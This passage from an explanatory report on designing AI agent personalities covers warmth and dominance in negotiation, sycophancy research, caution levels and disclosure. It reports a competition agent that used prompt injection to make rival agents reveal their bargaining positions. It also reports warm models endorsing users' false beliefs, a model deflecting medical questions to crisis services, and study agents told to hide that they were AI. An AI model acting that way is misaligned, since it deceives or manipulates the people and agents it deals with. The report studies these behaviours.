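Value claimed is what the agent obtains for its own side, and value created is the total benefit to both sides. The counterpart's satisfaction, which negotiation researchers call subjective value, is how the other party feels about the deal and how it was reached. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how much each result matters.

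Which profile is better depends on how much the team values each outcome. Suppose the workshop agent is negotiating with a caterer, and the team tries two profiles. On a scale from 0 to 10, the warmer profile scores 5 for value claimed, 8 for value created and 9 for satisfaction. The more dominant profile scores 8, 6 and 4. If the team will need the caterer again, it might choose weights of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, which give the warmer profile a total of 7.8 and the dominant profile 5.6. If the event is a one-off and only the price matters much, it might choose weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, which give the warmer profile 5.7 and the dominant profile 7.4.

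Vaccaro and Curhan claim that AI agents have four advantages over human participants in such research. The first is precision, because a researcher can set an agent's warmth and dominance at 50 out of 100, whereas people interpret "somewhat warm" differently. The second is repertoire. Few people can stay both very warm and very dominant, but an agent can, although counterparts might find the combination unnatural. The third is consistency, since an agent can stay warm towards a hostile counterpart and start the next negotiation unaffected by the last. The fourth is scalability, because thousands of agents can negotiate in parallel and finish in hours a study that would take months with people.

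They propose six questions for this research:

1. Which combination of warmth and dominance works best, and for which result? Earlier findings conflict. In one study by Jeong and colleagues, warm messages led to worse economic results when the parties were haggling over a price. Kopelman and colleagues found that showing positive emotion helped people close deals and win concessions.
2. How does the best combination depend on the situation? Sinaceur and Tiedens found that anger won concessions only from people with poor alternatives. Researchers could vary the agent's profile, the type of negotiation and each side's power in one experiment.
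3. How does it depend on the other party? Interpersonal theory predicts that warmth invites warmth and that dominance invites submission. Pairing every profile with every other would show when contrast helps and when similarity does.
4. When in a negotiation, or a series of them, does each trait matter? Warmth may help most early on, while trust is forming, and dominance near the end. An agent could switch from one to the other at a set moment, which people cannot do reliably.
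5. Do people respond to a warm or dominant AI as they do to a person? The evidence is mixed. Vaccaro and Curhan suggest running large experiments between AI agents and using smaller human samples to correct the results.
6. Does another personality model predict results better? The same negotiations could show, for example, whether Machiavellianism is anything more than high dominance with low warmth, or whether conscientiousness matters separately.

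Vaccaro and Curhan also name three limitations. First, an agent's warm behaviour may not reflect the lasting dispositions of a warm person, which limits what experiments on agents can reveal about people. Second, the numbers are not calibrated, so raising warmth from 60 to 70 may change behaviour more or less than raising it from 70 to 80, and the effect may differ in another negotiation. Third, the same profile may produce different behaviour on a different underlying model, so researchers need to replicate their results across models. The second limitation considerably weakens the claim of precision, because an exact number in a prompt does not guarantee an exact amount of warmth.

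### Evidence from a negotiation competition

The main evidence for the proposal comes from a competition that Vaccaro, Curhan and others had already run, described in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro et al., 2025). They invited 253 people from more than 50 countries to write instructions for a negotiating agent. Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini and negotiated with every other, for a total of about 120,000 negotiations. In the final round, the agents haggled over a chair, a distributive negotiation in which one side's gain is the other's loss. They also negotiated a lease and a job offer, integrative negotiations in which the parties had several issues to settle and could both gain by trading concessions.

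A language model, GPT-4.5, rated each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth and dominance, and one of the researchers checked a sample. Vaccaro and colleagues then estimated how each trait related to the results while holding the other constant:

result = baseline + (b₁ × warmth) + (b₂ × dominance) + error

Warmer agents reached more deals and left their counterparts more satisfied in both kinds of negotiation. In integrative negotiations, they also created more value and earned more points. But among negotiations that ended in a deal, warmer agents earned fewer points. Both findings can hold because warmer agents reached more deals. For example, a warm agent that closes 90 deals in 100 negotiations at 50 points each averages 45 points per negotiation, while a colder agent that closes 60 deals at 60 points each averages 36.

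Dominant agents earned more points when they reached a deal, but they created less value with their counterparts. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant interaction between warmth and dominance, so there is no evidence that an agent very high in both gains more than the sum of the separate effects. A later version of the study, published in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026, covered over 180,000 negotiations. In Vaccaro and Curhan's summary, warmth was linked to better results on every key measure, and dominance was linked especially to claiming value.

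These are correlations, because the entrants chose how warm to make their agents. Someone who asked for warmth may also have written better instructions in other ways. An experiment would have to change only the warmth and keep the rest of the instructions the same. The evidence about people is also limited. Human and AI ratings of satisfaction correlated at 0.54, which suggests that people notice some of the same things as agents, but not that a warm agent would get the same deals from people.

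The two most striking entries also succeeded through methods that the circumplex does not describe. The agent with the best combined performance reasoned through its goals, limits and likely trade-offs before it began. It reached agreement in 81% of its negotiations and ranked in the 93rd percentile or higher for value created, value claimed and the counterpart's satisfaction. The agent that claimed the most value used prompt injection, hiding commands in its messages that made opposing AI agents reveal their bargaining positions. It ranked in the bottom 4% for the counterpart's satisfaction. Its success also qualifies the claim that AI agents are consistent, since a counterpart that can make an agent reveal confidential information may also be able to change the agent's manner.

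### Dimensions derived from machines

Some researchers have built trait models for machines by repeating the early steps of personality psychology. *Developing a Personality Model for Speech-based Conversational Agents Using the Psycholexical Approach* (Völkel et al., 2020) reports ten dimensions, found by factor analysis of words that people use for voice assistants. The words came from experiments and customer reviews. Three dimensions describe faults (unstable, dysfunctional and confrontational), four concern sociability (approachable, social-assisting, social-entertaining and social-inclined), and the other three are serviceable, artificial and self-conscious.

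This vocabulary covers traits that people notice in a machine and would rarely attribute to a friend, but it mixes manner with capability. The words for "serviceable", for example, include accurate, knowledgeable and user-friendly. The dimensions also give little guidance on how to produce the behaviour, a problem that the later article *Personalised Chats with Voice Assistants* describes as unsolved.

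Kovačević and colleagues developed eight personality dimensions for GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model: decency, profoundness, instability, vibrancy, engagement, neuroticism, serviceability and subservience. These are easier to turn into behaviour, at least in the form used by Jayasiriwardene and colleagues, who gave each dimension five levels and wrote a description of the behaviour at each level. In their study, people adjusted a chatbot with sliders. Some dimensions are hard to set separately, though. For example, it is difficult to picture an agent that is both highly neurotic and perfectly stable.

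Kovačević and colleagues later worked with only five dimensions: vibrancy, conscientiousness, civility, artificiality and neuroticism. Two of these have the same names as Big Five traits. Dregger and colleagues think the reduction suggests that the original list overlapped with older models. They warn that researchers who start from machine data may rediscover familiar traits and give them new names. The shorter list also leaves out subservience, which matters a good deal for an agent that has to contradict its user.

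Other researchers have looked for dimensions on which language models differ. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) introduced 300 questionnaire items about habits such as refusing harmless requests and adding disclaimers nobody asked for. The models' answers yielded five factors: responsiveness, deference, boldness, guardedness and verbosity. None had a statistically reliable correlation with a Big Five trait, but the largest correlation was 0.53, and a sample of 25 models is too small to rule out considerable overlap.

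*MTI* (2026) describes a "temperament index" that profiles AI agents on four axes by observing their behaviour instead of using questionnaires. In one of its examples, two equally capable models may differ in whether they give in under pressure. That difference would matter if the workshop user insisted that the room was big enough.

### The dispute over human traits

The main objection to borrowing a human personality model is that trait structures describe how people differ. Sociable people also tend to be energetic, so the two traits share a factor, but they need not go together in a language model. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) reviews several tests of language models' questionnaire answers and concludes that the structures found in people fit those answers poorly. Dregger and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Zierahn and others that adapted Big Five questions for language models.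 The questions suited the models well individually, but the answers still did not form the expected five factors.

Users' perceptions do not follow the human pattern closely either. Dregger and colleagues tested a hybrid model with seven dimensions: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, humour, honesty, artificiality and serviceability. Across three experiments with 395 people, agreeableness and conscientiousness partly carried over, but extraversion did not emerge as a separate dimension. This is a problem for designers because experts had rated extraversion among the most relevant traits for a chatbot. If users do not see extraversion as a single trait, "more extraverted" is a poor instruction, and "more assertive" is safer.

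There are two reasons not to abandon human traits on this evidence. First, the tests may be at fault. *From Prompts to Constructs* describes an analysis of models' free-form writing that found values organised largely as psychologists expect in people. Second, the human vocabulary does not seem to be the only problem, since Contreras found that models' descriptions of themselves barely matched their behaviour even on dimensions derived from models.

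The second is that a trait can work as a control without being a psychological fact about the agent. A designer needs to know that increasing "assertiveness" will make the agent raise problems sooner, but assertiveness need not be a natural division of the model's behaviour. *Persona Cartography* offers some support, describing small add-ons to language models, one for each Big Five trait, that researchers could strengthen, reverse and combine by simple arithmetic. So do the Myers-Briggs experiments, in which a typology with a poor scientific reputation still changed how often agents defected, perhaps because the models' training data includes a great deal about how each type is supposed to behave.

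This reply justifies using trait words in a specification, provided that testers check what each one changes, but it does not justify assuming that findings about people apply to agents. Conscientious employees may do better work, for example, but an agent told to be conscientious may only sound careful. The reply also doesn't help if adjusting one setting changes several traits at once. *Persona Cartography* also raises the possibility that models have characters that no human test would reveal, which a designer who checks only the familiar traits would miss.

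| Model | Continuous? | Can designers set the dimensions separately? | Observable in behaviour? | Does it predict task results? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Five | Yes | Partly, with some overlap inside models | Yes, if the designer uses facets and examples | Uncertain, since self-descriptions hardly predict behaviour |
| Myers-Briggs | Only if the types become scales | Partly, as sensing and intuition separate weakly | Yes, in stories and games | It changes moves in games, but a plain instruction might too |
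| Circumplex | Yes, though the steps may be unequal | Yes in theory | Yes, in dealings with others | Correlates with negotiation results |
| Ten dimensions for voice assistants | Yes | Several social dimensions overlap | Partly, because some describe capability | Not established |
| Eight dimensions for GPT-3 | Yes, usually in five steps | Instability and neuroticism overlap | Yes, if every level has a description | Not established |

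For an agent that works with people, the circumplex is the best starting point because it has only two dimensions to test and some evidence from actual tasks. But it doesn't cover diligence, so most teams will need to add conscientiousness from the Big Five. The machine-derived dimensions are most useful as a list of side effects to check, such as whether a warmer agent has also become wordier or more deferential.

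### One behaviour in three models

The differences are easier to see in a single requirement. Suppose the workshop agent must tell the user that the plan has a flaw. A designer might specify this in three of the models as follows.

| Model | Possible specification | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Big Five | High assertiveness, responsibility and respectfulness, with moderate trust | Honesty, and what to do if the user disagrees |
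| Circumplex | Warmth 70 and dominance 65 out of 100 | Whether the agent checks the plan in the first place |
| Eight dimensions | Low subservience and neuroticism, with high serviceability and decency | Whether the agent may change the plan itself |

The Big Five version has to specify facets, the narrower traits within each factor. "High agreeableness" would make the agent respectful but also more trusting, and a trusting agent might accept the user's assurance that 80 people will fit. The designer also has to specify honesty separately, and could take it from HEXACO, a six-factor relative of the Big Five. Besta and colleagues describe HEXACO's extra dimension as covering sincerity, fairness and modesty.

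The designer can use the circumplex to describe the warning's tone exactly, but not its basis. An agent with this profile could firmly and kindly give the user a mistaken warning about a room that in fact seats 100, because the two numbers don't specify whether it should compare the guest list with the room's capacity.

Of the eight dimensions, low subservience comes closest to the requirement, since the agent must be willing to contradict its user. But an agent low in subservience might also move the event to another room without asking. High serviceability could have the opposite effect, leading the agent to book whatever the user requested. Measuring the result is also difficult, because the ten-dimension model for voice assistants includes "faultfinding" among the words that describe an unstable assistant. An agent that correctly points out a flaw might therefore receive a worse stability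 rating.

Behaviour rules are needed to set how serious a flaw must be before the agent mentions it, when to mention it, and what to do if the user overrules the warning, because none of the three specifications covers these points. A workable specification could combine warmth of 70, dominance of 65 and high conscientiousness with three instructions: check the headcount against the capacity of every room, report any shortfall before making another booking, and leave the final decision to the user. Because "65" has no fixed meaning, the specification should also include a sample message, such as "You have 80 guests for lunch and the room seats 50. I've paused the other bookings. The hall downstairs seats 90 and is free that day. Would you like me to switch?"

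## Setting trait levels for warranted trust

Once a team has chosen its agent's traits, it has to decide how warm, cautious and ready to disagree the agent should be. It can set these levels for warranted trust, which means that people's reliance on the agent matches how reliable it is. This is a better aim than trying several levels and keeping the one that users trust most, because people can also trust an agent that is wrong.

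### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Suppose the workshop agent answers 100 questions for its user and gets 80 right. Sixty of the questions are about rooms and prices, which the agent looks up in a booking system, and it gets 57 of these right. The other 40 are about guests' dietary needs, which it guesses from their emails, and it gets 23 of these right. The user could work out any answer alone in five minutes, and would be right 90% of the time.

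| What the user does | Wrong answers | Time spent |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts every answer | 20 | None |
| Ignores the agent and works out every answer | 10 | 8 hours 20 minutes |
| Accepts the answers on rooms and prices, and works out the dietary needs | 7 | 3 hours 20 minutes |

Users who accept everything the agent says over-rely on it, and users who ignore it under-rely on it. *Personality-Driven AI Agents* (Garg, M and DeLaPena, 2026) summarises earlier research showing that too much trust leads people to accept errors uncritically, while too little leads them to stop using systems that work. The user who checks only the dietary needs makes the fewest errors because they know which answers to trust.

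The agent's manner can make this easier or harder. If it writes "Seats 50, confirmed!" and "Vegetarian, confirmed!", a fact from the booking system looks the same as a guess. If it writes "I'm guessing from her email that she's vegetarian", the user knows what to check. A team can measure the effect of a trait level with two rates:

over-reliance = wrong answers the user accepts ÷ all wrong answers

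under-reliance = right answers the user rejects ÷ all right answers

A friendlier tone might make people accept more right answers and more wrong ones. A survey would show higher trust, but whether users are better off depends on how much accepting a wrong answer harms them compared with rejecting a right one.

### What warmth training did to accuracy

Warmth is the trait with the best evidence of a downside. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, April 2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tested five models from 2024: Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o. They define a model's warmth as the degree to which its replies lead users to infer good intentions, as friendly and sociable replies tend to do.

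To make the models warmer, Ibrahim and colleagues started with 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT, containing 3,667 replies. GPT-4o rewrote every reply in a warmer style, with instructions to keep the meaning and facts the same. The researchers then trained each model further on the rewritten replies, a process called fine-tuning. They compared each original model with the version that had gone through the examples twice, since warmth rose little after that.

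Both versions answered questions from four tests. The table gives the average rise in the error rate after warmth training.

| Test | What it covers | Rise in error rate |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Medical knowledge | 8.6 percentage points |
| TruthfulQA | Common falsehoods | 8.4 percentage points |
| Disinfo | Conspiracy theories and disinformation | 5.4 percentage points |
| TriviaQA | General knowledge | 4.9 percentage points |

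The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, depending on the test. Warmth training raised the probability of a wrong answer by 7.43 percentage points across all tests and models, and every model became less accurate.

Accounts of the study often give larger or vaguer figures. An error rate that rises from 10% to 17% has risen by 7 percentage points, which is a relative increase of 70%. The average relative increase in the study was 60.3%. The paper's abstract mentions increases of 10 to 30 percentage points, but these can only describe the worse cases, since the average rise was below 9 points on every test. The university's press release, *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner, 2026), changes this to "between 10 and 30 per cent more mistakes", which is a different claim and well below the relative increase in the paper.

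Warm models did worse still when users said they believed something false. Ibrahim and colleagues added a wrong answer to the question, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." This raised the error rates of both versions, but the warm models' rate was now 11 percentage points higher than the originals'. Each model also answered the same question without the false belief, so the researchers could separate sycophancy from ignorance. One user asked whether Hitler had escaped to Argentina and said they thought he had. The original model replied that he had died in Berlin, while the warm one suggested that declassified documents supported the escape.

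The gap between warm and original models also varied with the emotion the user expressed. It grew from 7.43 to 11.9 percentage points when the user mentioned feeling sad, and shrank to 5.24 points when the user expressed admiration for the model. Anger, happiness and closeness made no significant difference. When a message combined emotion with a false belief, the warm models made 12.1 points more errors, compared with 6.8 points for plain questions in the same analysis. Warm models are least reliable on messages like this one from a workshop organiser: "I'm so worn out by this, but I'm sure 80 people will fit."

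Ibrahim and colleagues tried to rule out other explanations for the warm models' higher error rates. The warm models did about as well as the originals on broad tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They refused harmful requests about as often. Their answers were shorter, but after adjusting for length the rise in errors was still 6.99 points. The team also fine-tuned Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold style that was direct and emotionally neutral. The effect on error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. Cold models had lower error rates than warm ones in every condition, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of them.

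The three models prompted to be warm also tended to become less accurate, but by smaller amounts and less consistently than models trained to be warm. Accuracy still fell by as much as 14 points for Qwen-32b and 12 for Llama-70b when the user stated a false belief. Adding "be warm" to an agent's instructions is therefore less risky than training it to be warm, but the effect on accuracy still needs testing.

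### Is warmth itself to blame?

Part of the loss of accuracy may come from the kind of warmth the models learned. An earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), includes the rewriting instructions, which told GPT-4o to write like the user's "closest and most supportive friend", offer reassurance and validate the user's feelings. Friends who offer reassurance don't always correct mistakes. The persona selection model would predict some loss of accuracy from this, because the training examples favour a character who puts comfort first. An agent can be warm in more limited ways, such as thanking the user for the guest list or acknowledging that moving the lunch is a nuisance.

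In October 2026, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) posed a more direct challenge in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They argue that fine-tuning on casual conversations harms models whatever the tone. They trained three small models on 15,870 conversations from the same public collection, with one version of each model learning from the original replies and another from warm rewrites. The original replies often did as much damage as the warm ones, or more. Llama's score on TruthfulQA fell by 9 percentage points in both versions. DeepSeek's score on a mathematics test fell by 27 points after training on the original replies and by 23 after training on the warm ones.

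This seems to contradict the cold-trained comparison, in which fine-tuning on the same conversations did little harm. Model size may explain some of the difference. Ibrahim and colleagues used three of their larger models for the cold comparison, whereas Shi and colleagues used models of about 8 billion parameters, which may be easier to damage. Shi and colleagues also used almost ten times as many conversations. Their objection is therefore strongest for small models and does little to weaken the results for GPT-4o and Llama-70b.

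Shi and colleagues then tried to train warmth without the loss. They built two versions of a set of 4,803 examples that resembled the tasks in their tests. In the first, every reply was warm. In the second, the tone depended on the task: direct for mathematics, firm where a user might be seeking agreement, professional for medical questions and warm for emotional support. Training on the uniformly warm replies eliminated most of the earlier losses. Llama, for instance, scored the same as before on TruthfulQA and TriviaQA.

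Honesty under pressure was the exception. On MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs when a prompt pushes it to, uniform warmth lowered the score by 23 points for Llama, 13 for DeepSeek and 9 for Qwen. With tone matched to the task, Llama lost 8 points and DeepSeek 6, while Qwen gained 20. Shi and colleagues did not train the models on these examples in a neutral tone, so they cannot say how much of the fall came from warmth. But the uniformly warm version was less honest than the task-matched one in all three models, which is a good reason not to apply the same warmth to every message.

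Their prompting experiments support the same conclusion. Prompting GPT-4o-mini to be warm everywhere reduced its TriviaQA score from 73% to 62%. A prompt for warmth in response to emotional content and directness on facts produced the best TriviaQA score of the eight prompts they tried. However, the effects varied by model. The general warmth prompt halved Llama's score on medical reasoning but raised its mathematics score from 39% to 65%, perhaps because a long prompt encouraged it to reason.

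It is also unclear how far the finding about sadness generalises. Shi and colleagues added sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks to test questions, and honesty on MASK improved in all six model versions. Accuracy on medical reasoning fell in five of the six. The original Llama dropped from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes directed people to crisis services instead of answering the question. Emotional messages can therefore make an agent overcautious as well as too agreeable, and a team should test for both.

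These studies suggest that an agent can be warm without being less accurate, but that the easy ways of making it warm often reduce its accuracy. Nobody has yet repeated the full comparison on the much stronger models of late 2026, so a team using one has to measure any loss of accuracy itself.

### Sycophancy as a side effect

An agent can become sycophantic without being told to flatter. Agreeableness is the trait most likely to cause this, because it combines kindness with a wish to avoid conflict. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai, 2026) tested 13 small models with 275 fictional personas, from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators. Each persona responded to 4,950 messages in which a user stated an opinion and asked for agreement. In 9 of the 13 models, more agreeable personas agreed with users more often. The correlation reached 0.87 for Llama 3.1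 8B, though one model, GPT-OSS 20B, showed the opposite pattern.

In most of the models, the personas agreed with users less often than the same model did with no persona, so these results are not evidence that giving an agent a personality makes it sycophantic. Llama 3.1 8B agreed 36% of the time by default, but only 5% on average across the personas. Shah and colleagues counted agreement by looking for key phrases, and some of the agreement was harmless because many of the opinions had no right answer. Their results are best read as a warning about the level of agreeableness, since the accommodating personas in a set need the closest checks.

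In *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) tried to separate warmth from sycophancy in Llama 2 7B Chat, a model from 2023. They used steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it writes. The model initially scored 85% for sycophancy and 61.5% for warmth. Steering it away from sycophancy alone cut sycophancy to 46%, but warmth fell to 26.5%. When they also steered it towards warmth, using a method that keeps the two adjustments from interfering, sycophancy was 51.5% and warmth rose to about 43%, which regained about half of the lost warmth.

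Training directly against sycophancy looks more promising. Anthropic reports that, after such training, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 when giving relationship guidance, and that the improvement extended to other subjects. If this holds generally, developers can make an agent more candid without making it colder.

*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) describes the opposite error, in which reducing sycophancy can stop a model from changing its mind when it should. If the user replies that the venue removed a partition last month and the room now seats 100, the agent should check this and, if it is correct, withdraw its warning. A specification needs to include new evidence as a reason to change position and exclude repetition, annoyance and flattery.

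### Caution and confidence

The second choice is how much doubt the agent should express and how much it should check before acting. Garg and colleagues at Amazon studied this with 14 software developers at a large technology company. The developers had an average of 6.2 years' professional experience, and all regularly used AI coding agents. Each worked with three versions of the same agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in varying order. The task was refactoring, which means rewriting code to make it easier to read and maintain without changing what it does.

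The baseline version had no added personality. The other two had profiles written as P(O, C, E, A, N), with a level from 1 to 5 for each of the Big Five traits. The "Cautious Guardian" was P(2,5,2,3,4) and the "Decision Builder" was P(4,3,4,3,2). Garg and colleagues also described the behaviour they expected from each profile and gave the agent these descriptions as configuration files.

| Situation | Cautious Guardian | Decision Builder |
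|---|---|---|
| Planning | Proposes one low-risk approach and asks how much risk is acceptable | Proposes two or three approaches, compares them and recommends one |
| Checking | Lists four or five detailed steps and what might go wrong | Lists two or three steps and the main risks |
| User asks for smaller changes | Agrees at once | Acknowledges the concern and negotiates an adapted solution |
| Expressing doubt | Hedges and points out uncertainties | Sounds confident and hedges little |

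The agents largely followed these descriptions. A researcher counted behaviours in the transcripts. The Cautious Guardian averaged 5.0 checking steps and 6.8 expressions of uncertainty per session, compared with 2.9 and 2.7 for the Decision Builder. The Decision Builder proposed more alternatives, averaging 2.6 compared with 1.1 for the Cautious Guardian. The developers noticed the differences in risk warnings, exploration and thoroughness, but did not reliably see one agent as more proactive or collaborative than another.

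The trait labels fitted the behaviour less well. Garg and colleagues measured extraversion by the number of questions an agent asked. The Cautious Guardian had low extraversion but asked the most, because its file included an instruction to ask clarifying questions. This is another reason to treat the written behaviours rather than the five numbers as the real specification.

All 42 sessions ended with code that passed its tests, so the profiles did not stop the agent from completing its tasks. But this also limits what the study can show about warranted trust, because without failed tasks there was little chance to see whether a confident manner led developers to accept bad code or a cautious one helped them catch it.

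The developers rated their trust in each agent from 1 to 5. The standard deviation shows how widely the ratings varied.

| Agent | Average trust | Standard deviation | Developers who preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 3.43 | 0.65 | 1 |
| Cautious Guardian | 3.93 | 0.73 | 3 |
| Decision Builder | 3.36 | 1.28 | 7 |

One of the remaining three developers had no clear preference, and two rated all the agents poorly. None of the differences in average trust was statistically significant. The gap between the baseline and the Decision Builder equals the effect of one developer changing one rating by one point.

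Half of the 14 developers liked the Decision Builder best, yet it had the lowest average trust. Four found its confidence reckless and stopped trusting it, while three found the Cautious Guardian's checks excessive. The Cautious Guardian drew more consistent trust ratings than the Decision Builder, as Garg and colleagues stress, but the baseline, which had no designed personality, drew more consistent ratings than either.

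### Why the study does not show an inverted U

Garg and colleagues suggest from these reactions that traits follow an inverted-U curve, in which moderate levels build trust and extremes damage it. The idea is plausible, but three profiles and 14 people cannot establish it. Researchers would need to vary one trait over at least three levels while keeping the others fixed, and show that trust is higher in the middle than at both ends. The Cautious Guardian and the Decision Builder differ on four traits at once, so if a developer disliked the Decision Builder, the cause could have been its low neuroticism, its high extraversion or the combination. The baseline also cannot serve as the middle of the curve, because Garg and colleagues inferred its moderate levels from its behaviour instead of setting them.

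The averages do not form the expected shape. The most trusted agent had the most extreme setting in the study, a conscientiousness of 5. The Decision Builder, the only profile that specified moderate conscientiousness, divided people most. These results undermine the recommendation to use moderate conscientiousness by default.

Users can also complain about both extremes when trust does not peak at a middle level of caution. Suppose that half of users trust an agent more with every increase in caution, and the other half trust it less. Some will complain about the cautious agent and others about the confident one, although nobody prefers the middle. A better study would test perhaps five levels of caution with several hundred people. It would also use an agent that makes mistakes, to measure over-reliance and under-reliance as well as reported trust.

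Until someone runs that study, the safest approach is to make the agent's confidence depend on its evidence. The Cautious Guardian hedges about everything and the Decision Builder about very little, so neither helps a user tell a checked fact from a guess. The workshop agent should state plainly the room capacity it has looked up and say it is unsure of the diets it has inferred. It needs high conscientiousness in checking and an even tone in reporting, without the general worry that comes with high neuroticism.

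### Disagreement in a team

An agent that finds a fault has to disagree with someone, and in a group this affects everyone, not only the person it contradicts. In *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*, Yan, Han and colleagues (2025) studied 905 people who worked online in groups of three. Some groups were all human. In others, one or two members were AI agents with neutral names such as Kevin or Stuart. The researchers did not tell participants that a teammate might be an AI, and they instructed the agents never to reveal it.

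Each agent was either supportive or contrarian. Supportive agents encouraged people, affirmed their ideas and looked for consensus. Contrarian agents questioned assumptions and challenged whatever the group was about to agree on. The groups had ten minutes to discuss one of three tasks by text: ranking items for survival after a winter plane crash, deciding how a self-driving car should act in a moral dilemma, or inventing a film plot. Participants also did the task alone before and after the discussion.

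Contrarian agents lowered psychological safety, the sense that one can take risks and raise problems without punishment. It was 0.67 standard deviations lower in groups with one contrarian agent than in all-human groups, and 0.88 lower in groups with two. Supportive agents did not significantly change it. Independent raters scored discussions between two people and one agent 0.59 standard deviations higher than all-human discussions when the agent was supportive, and 0.86 lower when it was contrarian.

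Performance followed a different pattern. On most tasks, the agents made no significant difference to how much people improved. On the survival task, which has an expert solution, people improved more after working with one contrarian agent than after working in an all-human group. This suggests that discussions that feel worse can still lead to better answers, at least when there is a right answer. But people with two supportive agents also improved more, so the benefit did not depend on disagreement.

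The study cannot separate the effect of disagreeing from the effect of sounding hostile, because the contrarian agents used more negative and moralising language than the human participants, and a less positive tone. Yan and colleagues found that the lack of positive language accounted for part of the drop in discussion quality. The agents' role was also to challenge the group whether or not it was wrong. An agent that speaks up only when it has found a fault, and does so kindly, might avoid much of the harm. The experiment did not include such an agent, which would be warm and dominant on the circumplex.

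It also lasted ten minutes and involved strangers. Colleagues may come to welcome an agent's objections after seeing that these save them money, or they may learn to ignore an agent that objects to everything.

The opposite strategy, making an agent more critical to reduce flattery, has some support. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) reports that steering a model with ready-made personas can work about as well as steering designed to reduce sycophancy. But the results from teams suggest limiting how such an agent talks. It should criticise the plan and not the person, give its evidence, and stop once the group has made an informed decision.

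### Telling people what they are working with

Participants in the experiment by Yan and colleagues could hardly tell which teammates were AI. They identified AI teammates as AI 31% of the time, and human teammates as AI 28% of the time. If it matters to people whether a teammate is AI, someone therefore has to tell them, because they cannot be expected to find out for themselves.

Disclosure matters for warranted trust because people need to know what kind of evidence a teammate's opinion provides. For example, a planning committee might have one person and two agents that run on the same model. If the agents agree that the room is big enough, the person may feel outvoted by two independent colleagues, although both opinions could come from the same mistake. Disclosure also tells people whom to hold responsible and lets them decide what to share.

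Yan and colleagues conclude that disclosure alone is not enough, because the personas' effects remained after the analysis accounted for how well each participant had detected the agents. That evidence is indirect, since no group in the experiment was told at the start that a teammate was an AI, and guessing is different from being told. Disclosure might weaken the effects, leave them unchanged or create new ones. Yan and colleagues cite earlier research in which people were less satisfied when they suspected that an AI had written a message, even though communication had improved.

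A team should therefore give people a disclosure notice, but not count on it to make up for badly chosen trait levels. In the notice, the team should tell people that the agent is an AI and describe any setting that could affect their judgement, as in "I'm an AI tool, and the organisers have set me to look for problems in plans." "Tool" is a safer word than "employee", given Wiles and colleagues' findings on the label "AI employee". If several agents share a model, the team should disclose that too.

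### A procedure for choosing the levels

No study provides the right number for any trait, so a team has to reason from the costs of the agent's mistakes. An agent that reviews plans can make two kinds. It can miss a real problem, or it can raise a false alarm. If p is the probability that a problem is real, a warning is worth giving when

p × cost of missing it > (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm

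This is the same as saying that p must exceed

cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of missing the problem)

Suppose a false alarm wastes £15 of the user's time. If an overfull room would cost £600 to put right, the agent should warn the user when the probability of a problem is above 2.4%. If a misprint in the programme would cost £5, it should wait until it is 75% sure. A single level of "caution" therefore won't work, because the agent should be quick to raise one kind of problem and slow to raise another. The calculation also leaves out the fact that users will stop reading warnings if 97 in 100 are false, so the agent should first make any check that costs less than interrupting the user.

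A team can then set the levels in this order.

1. List the decisions that the agent makes or influences, and note which of them the user can reverse.
2. For each decision, estimate how often the agent is right, what a missed problem would cost and what a false alarm would cost. Use real records where they exist. An overall accuracy of 80% can hide a task on which the agent is right barely half the time.
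3. Set conscientiousness by the cost of missed problems. Where that is high, require the agent to check specific facts before acting, and say which ones.
4. Tie expressions of confidence to evidence. Have the agent separate what it has looked up, what it has inferred and what it does not know.
5. Set warmth by what the user needs from the message, and define it through behaviour such as thanking people and acknowledging inconvenience. Leave out instructions to reassure users or to write like a close friend, unless tests show that accuracy holds up when users are sad or mistaken.
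6. Set dominance by how much harm silence would do. State when the agent must object, how often it may repeat an objection, what evidence should change its position and who makes the final decision.
7. Write the disclosure notice, including any trait setting that affects how people should weigh the agent's opinions.

The following levels for the workshop agent are starting points for testing.

| Task | Costlier mistake | Conscientiousness | Warmth | Dominance |
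|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggesting workshop themes | Rejecting a good idea too early | Moderate, with no checks until the user picks a theme | High | Low, offering options without pressing any of them |
| Booking a room with free cancellation | Neither, as both are cheap to correct | Moderate, with one check of capacity | Moderate | Moderate, reporting a shortfall and suggesting a fix |
| Paying a non-refundable deposit | Missing a problem | High, with checks of capacity, date and price | Moderate, with no reassurance about unchecked facts | High, stopping until the user confirms |
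| Answering an upset speaker who has misread the contract | Confirming the false belief | High, quoting the relevant clause | High towards the speaker, without softening the facts | Moderate, correcting the error once and clearly |

To adjust these levels, the team can plant some errors in the agent's work and measure how often users accept wrong answers and how often they reject right ones. If users accept too many wrong answers, the team should first make the agent show its evidence more clearly, then reduce any reassurance. If they reject too many right ones, the agent may be hedging about facts it has already checked. A higher average trust rating alone is no reason to keep a new level.

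## Building the personality into the agent

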